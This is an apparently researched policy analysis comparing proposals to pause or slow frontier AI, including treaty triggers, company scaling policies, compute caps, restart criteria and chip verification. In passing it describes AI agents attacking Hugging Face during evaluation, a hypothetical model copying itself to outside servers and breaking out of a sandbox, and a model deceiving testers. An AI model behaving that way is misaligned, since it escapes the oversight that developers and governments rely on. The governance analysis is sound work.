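A workable rule could require testers to show only that they can't rule out a specified danger, and then require the developer to stop until it has a convincing safety case. OpenAI applied the first part of this rule to itself in August 2026, when it slowed work on its model Astra because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The quality of the safety case would still be a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible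 Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety but warns that they may differ widely on what counts as a good risk assessment.

### How company triggers fared in 2026

Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023, with a trigger much like the treaty's. It pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026, having never paused under it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

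Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it will wait until its own protections are as good. It has no duty to wait if it is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation a treaty is supposed to prevent. An April update made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but that is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

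In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund were less troubled by the change than many critics were. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and earlier versions of the policy let it relax its protections if competitors lacked similar ones. They thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise that the company would not honour. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word.

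The most useful part of their analysis for a treaty is about incentives. Anthropic had a motive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. The rewrite also raised the next threshold for AI research. The old threshold was a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The new one is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, a description Anthropic had previously used for a higher level. Anthropic may have had good reasons to drop the lower threshold, but it did so two weeks after admitting that it was finding that threshold hard to rule out.

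OpenAI's trigger led to a partial pause. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of dangerous capability, and Astra seemed to be approaching the level called "Critical". On 7 August the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. By 18 August it had also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments behind the added urgency.

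OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that its model Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it broadly two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, and the company limited access to the most powerful cyber tools (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

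This is roughly how Karnofsky's if-then form should work. OpenAI found capability X, delayed until it believed mitigation Y was ready, and then went ahead. But OpenAI had defined X itself, in a framework much of which dates back to 2023. In less than four weeks, it found that Astra met the definition, chose Y and decided that Y was good enough. It was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The release would have surprised a state that expected "Critical" to mean a halt.

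OpenAI paused again in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. It also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

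These pauses are evidence against the claim that no company will ever stop on its own. They also support Anthropic's complaint about competition, since Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause hurt their company's competitive position and that they didn't know whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. Both companies now say they want common rules. Neither company has shown that a trigger works when the developer decides whether the condition has been met.

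### AI safety institutes as judges

Barten argued in TIME for leaving the decision to the AI safety institutes because they know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private companies that build them.

Governments have changed these bodies since he wrote. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with the job of arranging voluntary tests with industry. A treaty that relied on an institute's existing mandate would be fragile, because the next minister could change that mandate. The treaty should list the functions that each state's designated body must perform, whatever the body is called.

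The British and American AI safety institutes have relevant experience. In 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which shows that two governments can share this work. But the developers had agreed to those tests. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill has reason to avoid offending the company, and may see only what the company chooses to show. To judge whether a model is hiding an ability, testers would need legal rights to the model's weights, to its training records and to enough compute to run their own experiments. The institutes would also need to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

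The UK institute has said that evaluations can't currently "act as a 'certification' function". Under a treaty it would have to give a verdict anyway, with billions of dollars at stake. The voluntary arrangements don't let an institute order a halt. The 2025 treaty would leave enforcement to the states, so each would need a domestic law requiring it to act on the institutes' finding without a new political decision.

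Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company and prefer organisations whose revenue and reputation don't depend on it. A public institute passes this test easily, but it belongs to a government that may regard the same company as a national asset or use its models in the armed forces. Such a government would have the same motive that Williams and Freund identified in Anthropic for not declaring that a threshold has been crossed, which is to avoid what must follow. Fixed terms for directors, published reasons for decisions and protection for staff who report interference would help. An international panel with full access to the evidence would help more, but states with leading companies will resist it.

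### When two institutes disagree

The lack of a voting rule in the 2025 treaty matters because different rules produce very different errors. Suppose two institutes each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can order a pause, they will miss only 4% of dangerous models but stop 19% of harmless ones. If both must agree, they will stop just 1% of harmless models but miss 36% of dangerous ones. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because both would probably use similar tests and a model that deceived one might deceive the other. Under either rule, a second institute would then help less than in this example.

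Some disagreements have a technical solution. If institute A can repeatedly make a model break out of a sandbox and institute B can't, A's result should count for more, because B may have used worse methods. The two could repeat A's test together on hardware that neither controls. They would need an agreed protocol, which they should write before either starts testing a particular company's model.

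In other cases, both institutes agree that the model can break out but disagree about whether the company's safeguards are adequate. More testing may reduce this disagreement, but part of it reflects how much risk each government will accept. States would have to set a limit on acceptable risk when they negotiate the treaty, because testers have no special authority to choose it.

The treaty also needs to stop the developer from finishing the model during the dispute, without letting a rival state block it indefinitely. A short suspension, perhaps 30 days, after a single reasoned finding would be a sensible compromise. Before the suspension expires, there should be a joint retest and a binding decision by a larger panel. The state that asked for the suspension should have to disclose its evidence to the panel.

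## What would stop, for how long, and how work would restart

Recent designs for a pause differ widely on which work would have to end, which could go on and what would allow the parties to resume. The conditional treaty would halt a model after the AISIs judged it too dangerous. A draft agreement from MIRI would cap training and restrict research from the day it took effect. Under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, the United States and China would first slow AI down and later stop it for five years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing development without halting it.

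### What would have to stop

The conditional treaty has the narrowest halt. Under its 2025 terms, an order against M, the model in the earlier example, stops only M. Halting M's training may not be enough, because anyone who has a copy of the weights can still run them. If M can already copy itself to outside servers, the order would also have to restrict where the company stores M and whether anyone may use it.

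The draft agreement that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 would prohibit every new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from a coalition led by the United States and China, which would also monitor them. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. MIRI chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and limits set too high could be disastrous.

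Miotti's 2023 draft had the same upper limit, but it would have banned using models above the limit as well as training them. MIRI would let people keep using the models they have. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, could stay in service, although nobody could train another model on that scale.

MIRI would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second with no loss of efficiency, a small group could evade the approval rule by reaching 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need almost two years to break the ban by reaching 10²⁴ FLOP.

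A cap on training compute would not limit AI capabilities for long by itself. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer training at the cap could, after five years, match what had taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Inspectors would also have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, because after about two and a half years one chip could do the work that had taken 16. Eventually, ordinary home computers might become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven, and an approach other than today's deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

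The draft would restrict research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It exempts specialised applications such as self-driving cars. Developers with permission to train mid-sized models would have to use approved methods. But the research rules would not apply until the agreement took effect, so this research could continue during negotiations. If negotiations lasted three years, a model trained at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could be as capable as one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when negotiations began, unless negotiators lowered the limit.

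Plan A would allow much more AI development. In its scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's "linchpin" in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

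In Plan A, the capability level that brings on the pause in 2035 works much like the trigger of a conditional treaty. Until then, AI progresses mostly because developers have more compute, while the two governments hold back improvements in algorithms. Even so, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. MIRI wants to stop earlier, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. By the time Plan A pauses, AI could presumably do much of that research.

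Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued about whether Plan A restricts research enough. One feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such ideas. One of the scenario's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, though he was open to stricter rules if politicians would support them. Another participant noted that if only Washington and Beijing knew the algorithm, each could run it secretly. The agreement would then last only if each government was frightened enough not to run it, even though it could do so undetected.

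### Amodei's levels of agreement

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He does not mean a halt to training. He would start with evaluators inside the companies, then coordinate companies in democratic countries, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, though he thinks the order could vary.

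AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes the levels of international agreement that he has in mind, starting with the easiest:

- A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
- Tests of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop better versions of themselves.
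- "Full pacing", or even a pause, with governments substantially limiting the overall rate of AI development.

The bottom two levels would not stop any training. A model that failed its test could stay in use inside the company. A test before release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out while the company was still evaluating them. Amodei expects a speed limit to reduce strategic advantage only a little and potentially improve safety a lot. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent. He considers an agreement on a global pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

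He made the speed limit more concrete in November, when he outlined possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

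A waiting period matters more as AI gets faster at research. Suppose a company takes four months to build each generation of models with help from the previous one. An extra 14 days would hardly change its pace, while an extra 90 would reduce it from three generations a year to fewer than two. If AI could eventually do the same work in a day, a 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 14-day wait to about 24. None of these waits would cap how much more capable each generation could be, and the company could use its older models to work on the next one while it waited.

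The table compares the four designs. For Amodei, it shows only the speed limit, in the form he proposed for legislation.

| Design | What stops | What continues | When it begins | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | Work on a dangerous model (2025 version) or all potentially unsafe training (2024 version) | Other training and existing products | When the AISIs find the danger unacceptable | No agreed rule |
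| MIRI draft | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Existing models, smaller approved runs and specialised AI | When the agreement takes effect | Proven alignment methods and strong controls on misuse |
| Plan A | Rapid progress at first, then any progress beyond top human experts | Growth in compute, and AI up to expert level | Slowdown in 2029, pause in 2035 | Restart in 2040, after years of work on alignment |
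| Speed limit | Use of a new model to build its successor | Other training and research | With each powerful new model | The end of a wait of 60 to 90 days |

### What MIRI concedes

MIRI acknowledges that under its draft the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. The size of this loss is disputed. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people would die during a long halt who could have been saved. The draft permits specialised medical AI, which could recover some of the lost benefit, but perhaps not the part that depends on general systems doing research.

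The draft would also create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, because governments would gather AI chips in fewer places, monitor training and keep track of researchers. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, leaving one to ten people in control of it. It suggests limiting the danger with narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several states. But MIRI is comparing the draft with no agreement at all. A speed limit or a conditional treaty might also prevent such a concentration of power, with less surveillance.

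Under a joint cap, the United States would give up its lead in AI, because Chinese developers could legally catch up to the cap while American ones waited there. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. MIRI accepts losing the lead in exchange for an agreement, whereas Amodei wants to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible so that they can slow down without being overtaken.

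Verification could leak secrets, because inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. Industry and financial markets would also suffer, because investors have paid for chips expecting better models, and under the draft those chips would mostly be limited to running existing ones. MIRI also calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but sees no other way to keep the cap effective.

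### Whether to stop now or wait for a trigger

MIRI objects to waiting because the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous capability will appear. A trigger that depends on finding the capability may therefore come too late. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires much more intrusive checks. If the model can also do AI research, it may find more efficient methods that make a limit on chips less effective. Waiting also lets more chips spread around the world and gives governments more time to build secret data centres.

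People can also argue for weakening a trigger as it comes close to being met. Anthropic raised its threshold for AI research, perhaps for good reasons, when it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the old one. A state with a leading AI company would be tempted to do the same, and a numerical cap would give it less to argue about than a judgement about risk. Even so, MIRI's proposal would let governments change its thresholds after the agreement took effect, so a government under pressure from industry could demand a higher cap.

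Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight and believes that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The weakness of earlier models was a good reason to delay a pause until 2026, but it is no longer much of a reason to delay one. Since MIRI would leave existing models in use, researchers could keep studying them during a halt.

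In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. He would stop if he came to believe that it could not. The first reason counts against a halt by democracies alone, but much less against one that China also observes and others can verify. Even if AI can be built safely, that does not determine how fast to build it. Amodei runs a company that would lose heavily from a halt, although MIRI's researchers have no comparable stake in the benefits it would delay.

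He also worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of agents like the one at OpenAI could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. Governments would be unlikely to negotiate a global speed limit by then. National laws and safety measures inside companies are more likely to arrive in time, which may be why he began with them.

The strongest reason to make a slowdown conditional is that governments are more likely to agree to it than to an immediate halt. MIRI acknowledges that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but expects leaders to act once they understand the danger. It therefore proposes to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political support grows. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to Plan A on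 similar grounds, arguing that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change that the policy requires. He reports that the scenario's writers individually give it only a 3–15% chance of happening.

Political support might grow quickly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that it could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and that governments have made efforts on this scale before when they really wanted something. If so, an immediate halt would also be conditional in practice, because it would begin only once leaders were alarmed enough to sign it. A conditional treaty would let them commit earlier, while the commitment still seemed to demand little of them.

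Supporters of a conditional treaty and supporters of an immediate halt disagree about how likely states are to sign each agreement and how likely each is to work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that states have a 20% chance of signing a conditional treaty and that its trigger has a 30% chance of working in time. The treaty would then have a 6% chance of protecting people. An immediate halt with a 5% chance of being signed and an 80% chance of holding would have a 4% chance of protecting them. But if the trigger had only a 15% chance of working, the conditional treaty's chance would fall to 3%, and the immediate halt would be the better choice. Someone who trusts evaluations but doubts that politicians would agree to an immediate halt should therefore favour the conditional treaty, and someone with the opposite view should favour stopping now.

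States could combine these approaches. They could adopt a speed limit at once, register chips and large training runs, and agree that a specified finding would trigger MIRI's cap. This would not satisfy MIRI, since the dangerous model might already exist when the cap took effect. But it would avoid one of the worst problems with waiting, that governments would have to build the whole inspection system after the finding.

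### How long a pause would last

MIRI wants an agreement that could last for decades. It accepts that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race. But nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments would also need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. Leaders could shorten the halt if they later judged that acceptable. MIRI does not want to rely on early human-level AI to solve alignment quickly, because such systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem.

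The AI Futures Project is more sceptical that a halt would last. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the project's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. According to Friedman, the scenario's analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6.3% a year (0.937¹⁰ ≈ 0.52), and the agreement would have only about a 20% chance of lasting 25 years without collapse or serious impairment. The real risk might fall as the parties learned to trust each other or rise as cheating became easier, and a plan that needs 25 years depends heavily on which happens.

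If an agreement is likely to collapse, what researchers achieve beforehand matters. Plan A therefore tries to let alignment research move faster than other AI research. If nobody used a halt to solve alignment, it would only postpone the race, and could make it more abrupt if chips accumulated in the meantime. The scenario also includes a more restrictive alternative, Plan S, which one co-author told readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement might even be better than Plan A. Another participant wanted to keep some of Plan A's other measures but restrict the supply of compute instead of algorithms. He thought restricting compute could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

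In the same discussion, a reader proposed using a long halt to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. The author who replied thought that raising the whole population's intelligence would almost certainly take more than 30 years. He also feared that a small group of enhanced people might race to superintelligence even faster. A halt for this purpose might have to last for generations, whereas a halt for technical research could end when the research succeeded.

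US congressman Greg Casar and senator Bernie Sanders want no restart, and have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, Common Dreams reports. A permanent ban avoids the need to define sufficient evidence for a restart, but it would have to survive every future change of government, and it would forbid even a safe superintelligence.

### Evidence that would justify a restart

For a single model such as M, the company could first explain why M learned to copy itself, then correct the cause and predict how the new version would behave in tests it had not seen. Accurate predictions would be better evidence than a clean test result alone, because a company can train a model to pass a familiar test without removing the underlying fault.

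The AISIs would also have to limit the number of attempts. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the company retakes the test after making only superficial changes, and each result is independent, the chance of at least one false pass in k attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, or 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. A workable rule would count earlier failures as evidence and require a stronger case after each one.

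Ending a general halt would require much more. MIRI suggests that governments might wait for a strong field of alignment research with a multi-year record of solving the problems it takes on. They would also look for an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment, concentrated power or relations between states, and the details remain open to negotiation.

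The condition about methods is very hard to meet while a halt is in force. Even if researchers' methods worked perfectly on every model allowed under the cap, they could still fail on more advanced ones. MIRI itself expects much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that people could not recover from a failure. Amodei's bacteria comparison applies here too, although today's models are much closer to those systems than the models of 2023 were.

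A gradual restart would reduce this difficulty but not remove it. The international project could train a slightly larger model, compare its behaviour with predictions made beforehand, and continue only if the predictions were accurate. If each step tripled the permitted compute and was followed by six months of study, getting from 10²⁴ past 10²⁶ FLOP would take five steps, or two and a half years. A failed prediction would return the project to the previous step. But this procedure is safe only if trouble appears gradually, and a single innovation can be worth about two years of ordinary progress, as the transformer was.

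### Who would decide on a restart

Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. While they are the only two members, a majority vote requires both, so either could keep the halt in force by refusing to lift it. A state would have a reason to find the safety evidence unconvincing if it expected to lose a renewed race, and to accept it too easily if it expected to win.

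Scientists are a better choice for assessing the evidence, but they are far from agreement. In a 2023 survey that MIRI cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. LeCun might see no need for the halt, while some of MIRI's supporters might never consider the evidence sufficient to lift it. Since scientists will probably never be unanimous, governments could appoint a mixed panel before the halt began and have it publish its criteria, so that neither side could choose the judges after seeing the results.

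The companies should not decide when work restarts, although they will understand their own systems best. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan for coordination among leading companies because it would let "a handful of the most powerful labs" in one country set the limits, AP reports. A restart would make this conflict of interest worse, since the companies that wrote the safety standard would also be the first to profit from meeting it. The decision is also partly political. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement on its safety and strong public support.

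A treaty also needs a rule for what happens if the judges can't agree. The halt could expire unless the parties renew it, but then one state could end it by doing nothing. It could instead continue until the parties lift it, but then one state could prolong it indefinitely, and the others might eventually withdraw. The second rule is safer for a halt that began because of a demonstrated danger, provided the treaty sets review dates and requires any state that votes against a restart to name the evidence that would change its vote.

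Work could also restart without any such evidence. MIRI warns that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A government that suspected its rival of cheating might choose to race even if alignment research had made no progress.

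## Finding and counting AI chips

Most designs for a pause try to prevent such suspicion by tracking AI chips. Anyone can copy a training program in seconds, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could count almost every new chip by supervising these companies.

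*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that a treaty must supervise every group of chips large enough to be used to break it. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work.) Governments would have to prevent misuse of the chips they supervise, ensure that new chips go only to supervised sites, and find chips that are already hidden. Both researchers work at the Existential Risk Observatory, where Barten devised the conditional treaty.

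Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found that they focus mostly on chips already under supervision. Seven of the eight would send inspectors to supervised sites, but two contain no method for finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control new chips because the supply chain is so concentrated, and could shut down any supervised site they had doubts about. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as cheating comes to require fewer chips. Their group wants a treaty, which makes this unwelcome conclusion more credible. They assess only technical feasibility, not whether companies and governments would tolerate the intrusion.

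### From the factory to the data centre

Under a treaty, inspectors at a TSMC factory making processors for Nvidia could count the finished processors and compare the total with the parts that went in. If each processor needs six stacks of memory and the memory makers have delivered 600,000 stacks, the factory should have about 100,000 processors, or enough rejects to explain the difference. Six of the eight proposals would track chip production, though only three would send inspectors to the factories.

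A registry would then record each processor's serial number, owner and location. It would also record the buyer's name when Nvidia sold the processor, and the buyer would have to report any resale. American export law already requires something similar for some sales to China. Exporters of certain advanced chips must identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Such rules depend on honest paperwork, so governments would want to check it against bank and customs records.

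Customs records can point to diverted chips when two countries report different amounts for the same trade. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives an example in *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods only passing through a country, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

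Once a chip arrives, it could help confirm its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, and servers in several places can narrow down its location. But someone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the declared location, so today's chips would probably need better protection against tampering. An unplugged chip can't answer, and the treaty should treat a missing reply as grounds for an inspection.

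Inspectors at a data centre could check a random sample of serial numbers instead of every one. If 1% of the 100,000 chips declared at a site were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. If only 320 were missing, inspectors would have to check about 930. This works only if the inspectors choose the sample themselves and staff can't move chips between rooms ahead of them.

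These routine inspections cover sites that a state has declared. Six of the eight proposals add challenge inspections, which let one party demand access at short notice to a place it suspects. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware by hand.

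### How many chips a violation needs

The treaty's compute threshold determines how small a hidden cluster inspectors must be able to find:

chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

A chip spends part of its time waiting for data, so it achieves only a share of its peak speed, called its utilisation. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an H100 at 16-bit precision, and a utilisation of 40%. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. Completing a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time would take about 3,200 chips, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft, would take about 320.

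A developer willing to train for a full year could do the same runs with about 800 and 80 chips. Training at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 runs about twice as fast, could halve these numbers. Better algorithms would reduce them further. At the rate of progress MIRI assumes, a model that takes 3,200 chips today would take about 120 in three years.

These clusters are small compared with the orders that smugglers have already filled. The think tank CNAS (2025) describes reports that one smuggler handled an order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a customer in China. At 40% utilisation, a training run on those chips could exceed MIRI's cap in 12 days and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. At the same price per chip, a cluster of 320 would cost $16 million, which many companies and governments could easily afford.

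### Looking for hidden sites

The machines that do AI work need a building, electricity and cooling, which can help with verification even though the work itself leaves nothing to photograph. The table takes cooling equipment and power needs from Koopmanschap and Barten, and adds how much training a site of each size could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation. It counts chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of an H100.

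| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Training in 90 days (FLOP) | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 100 kW | 3.1 × 10²³ | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

The largest of these sites have conspicuous cooling towers. About 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, but only 3% of smaller buildings do. Ten thousand chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is a good reason to look closer. A site with 1,000 chips looks like an ordinary business from above. A single container with 100 chips has no distinctive exterior, yet its chips could exceed MIRI's cap in less than ten months.

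Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They admit that this limit depends on a single study by Joshua Clymer, who trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images, including infrared ones that record heat. Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across, but a state can bar them from its airspace.

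Satellite images can also expose false declarations about known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis with official records. The images contradicted some of the companies' claims, and the researchers warn against relying on announcements, construction timelines or permits alone.

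Electricity records offer separate evidence of data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 such mines, some using as much as 500 MW. A government could also keep a hidden site out of the utility's records by generating its own power for it. Searching for smaller sites would take much longer, because there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors visiting 300 sites a year could get through the larger ones in one to five years, but might need a century for the rest.

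Internet traffic would reveal little about a training cluster, because its chips exchange most of their data inside the building. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from an underground site's cooling system, but only from nearby, so they are useful only for confirming existing suspicions.

People may be the best source of information about small sites, but these sites also have fewer employees who might talk. If each employee has a 2% chance of reporting a secret project in any year, the chance that at least one does so is 64% at a site with 50 employees and 10% at a site with five. Protection and rewards for whistleblowers would raise both figures, but they might not reach employees whom a government watches closely.

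Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A cluster of 100,000 could do 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Remote sensing therefore can't enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP against a determined government, let alone MIRI's limit. Two of the eight proposals would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 320,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days. That limit would be far easier to police from outside, but it would permit much more capable models.

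A large data centre is visible from outside, but a container of AI chips is nearly invisible. An aerial photograph can't show what the chips are computing, just as it can't show what is inside a closed missile factory, so in both cases inspectors have to go in. They can do that once they know where to look, but small, undeclared sites are difficult to find.

### How many chips are missing

If governments controlled every new chip, they would need to search only for those sold before the treaty. Most of these would come under supervision when the parties declared what they had. But a state could leave a warehouse of chips out of its first declaration, and controls on new chips would not reveal it. Friedman objects to calling Plan A's verification trustless because each side would still have to trust the other's initial count, as well as the inspectors and their equipment.

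Sales records can test that count. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives Epoch's total as about 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, so the number of physical chips will differ. Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It also identified data centres that house 15% of the total, using only public sources and looking only for large sites.

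Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch did not trace to a particular company, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving, by their rough judgement, about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be 5% of the world's stock, while the 3,200 needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP are 0.016%. Even if governments reduced the error in their accounts to 1%, that error could hide enough chips for about 60 such runs at once.

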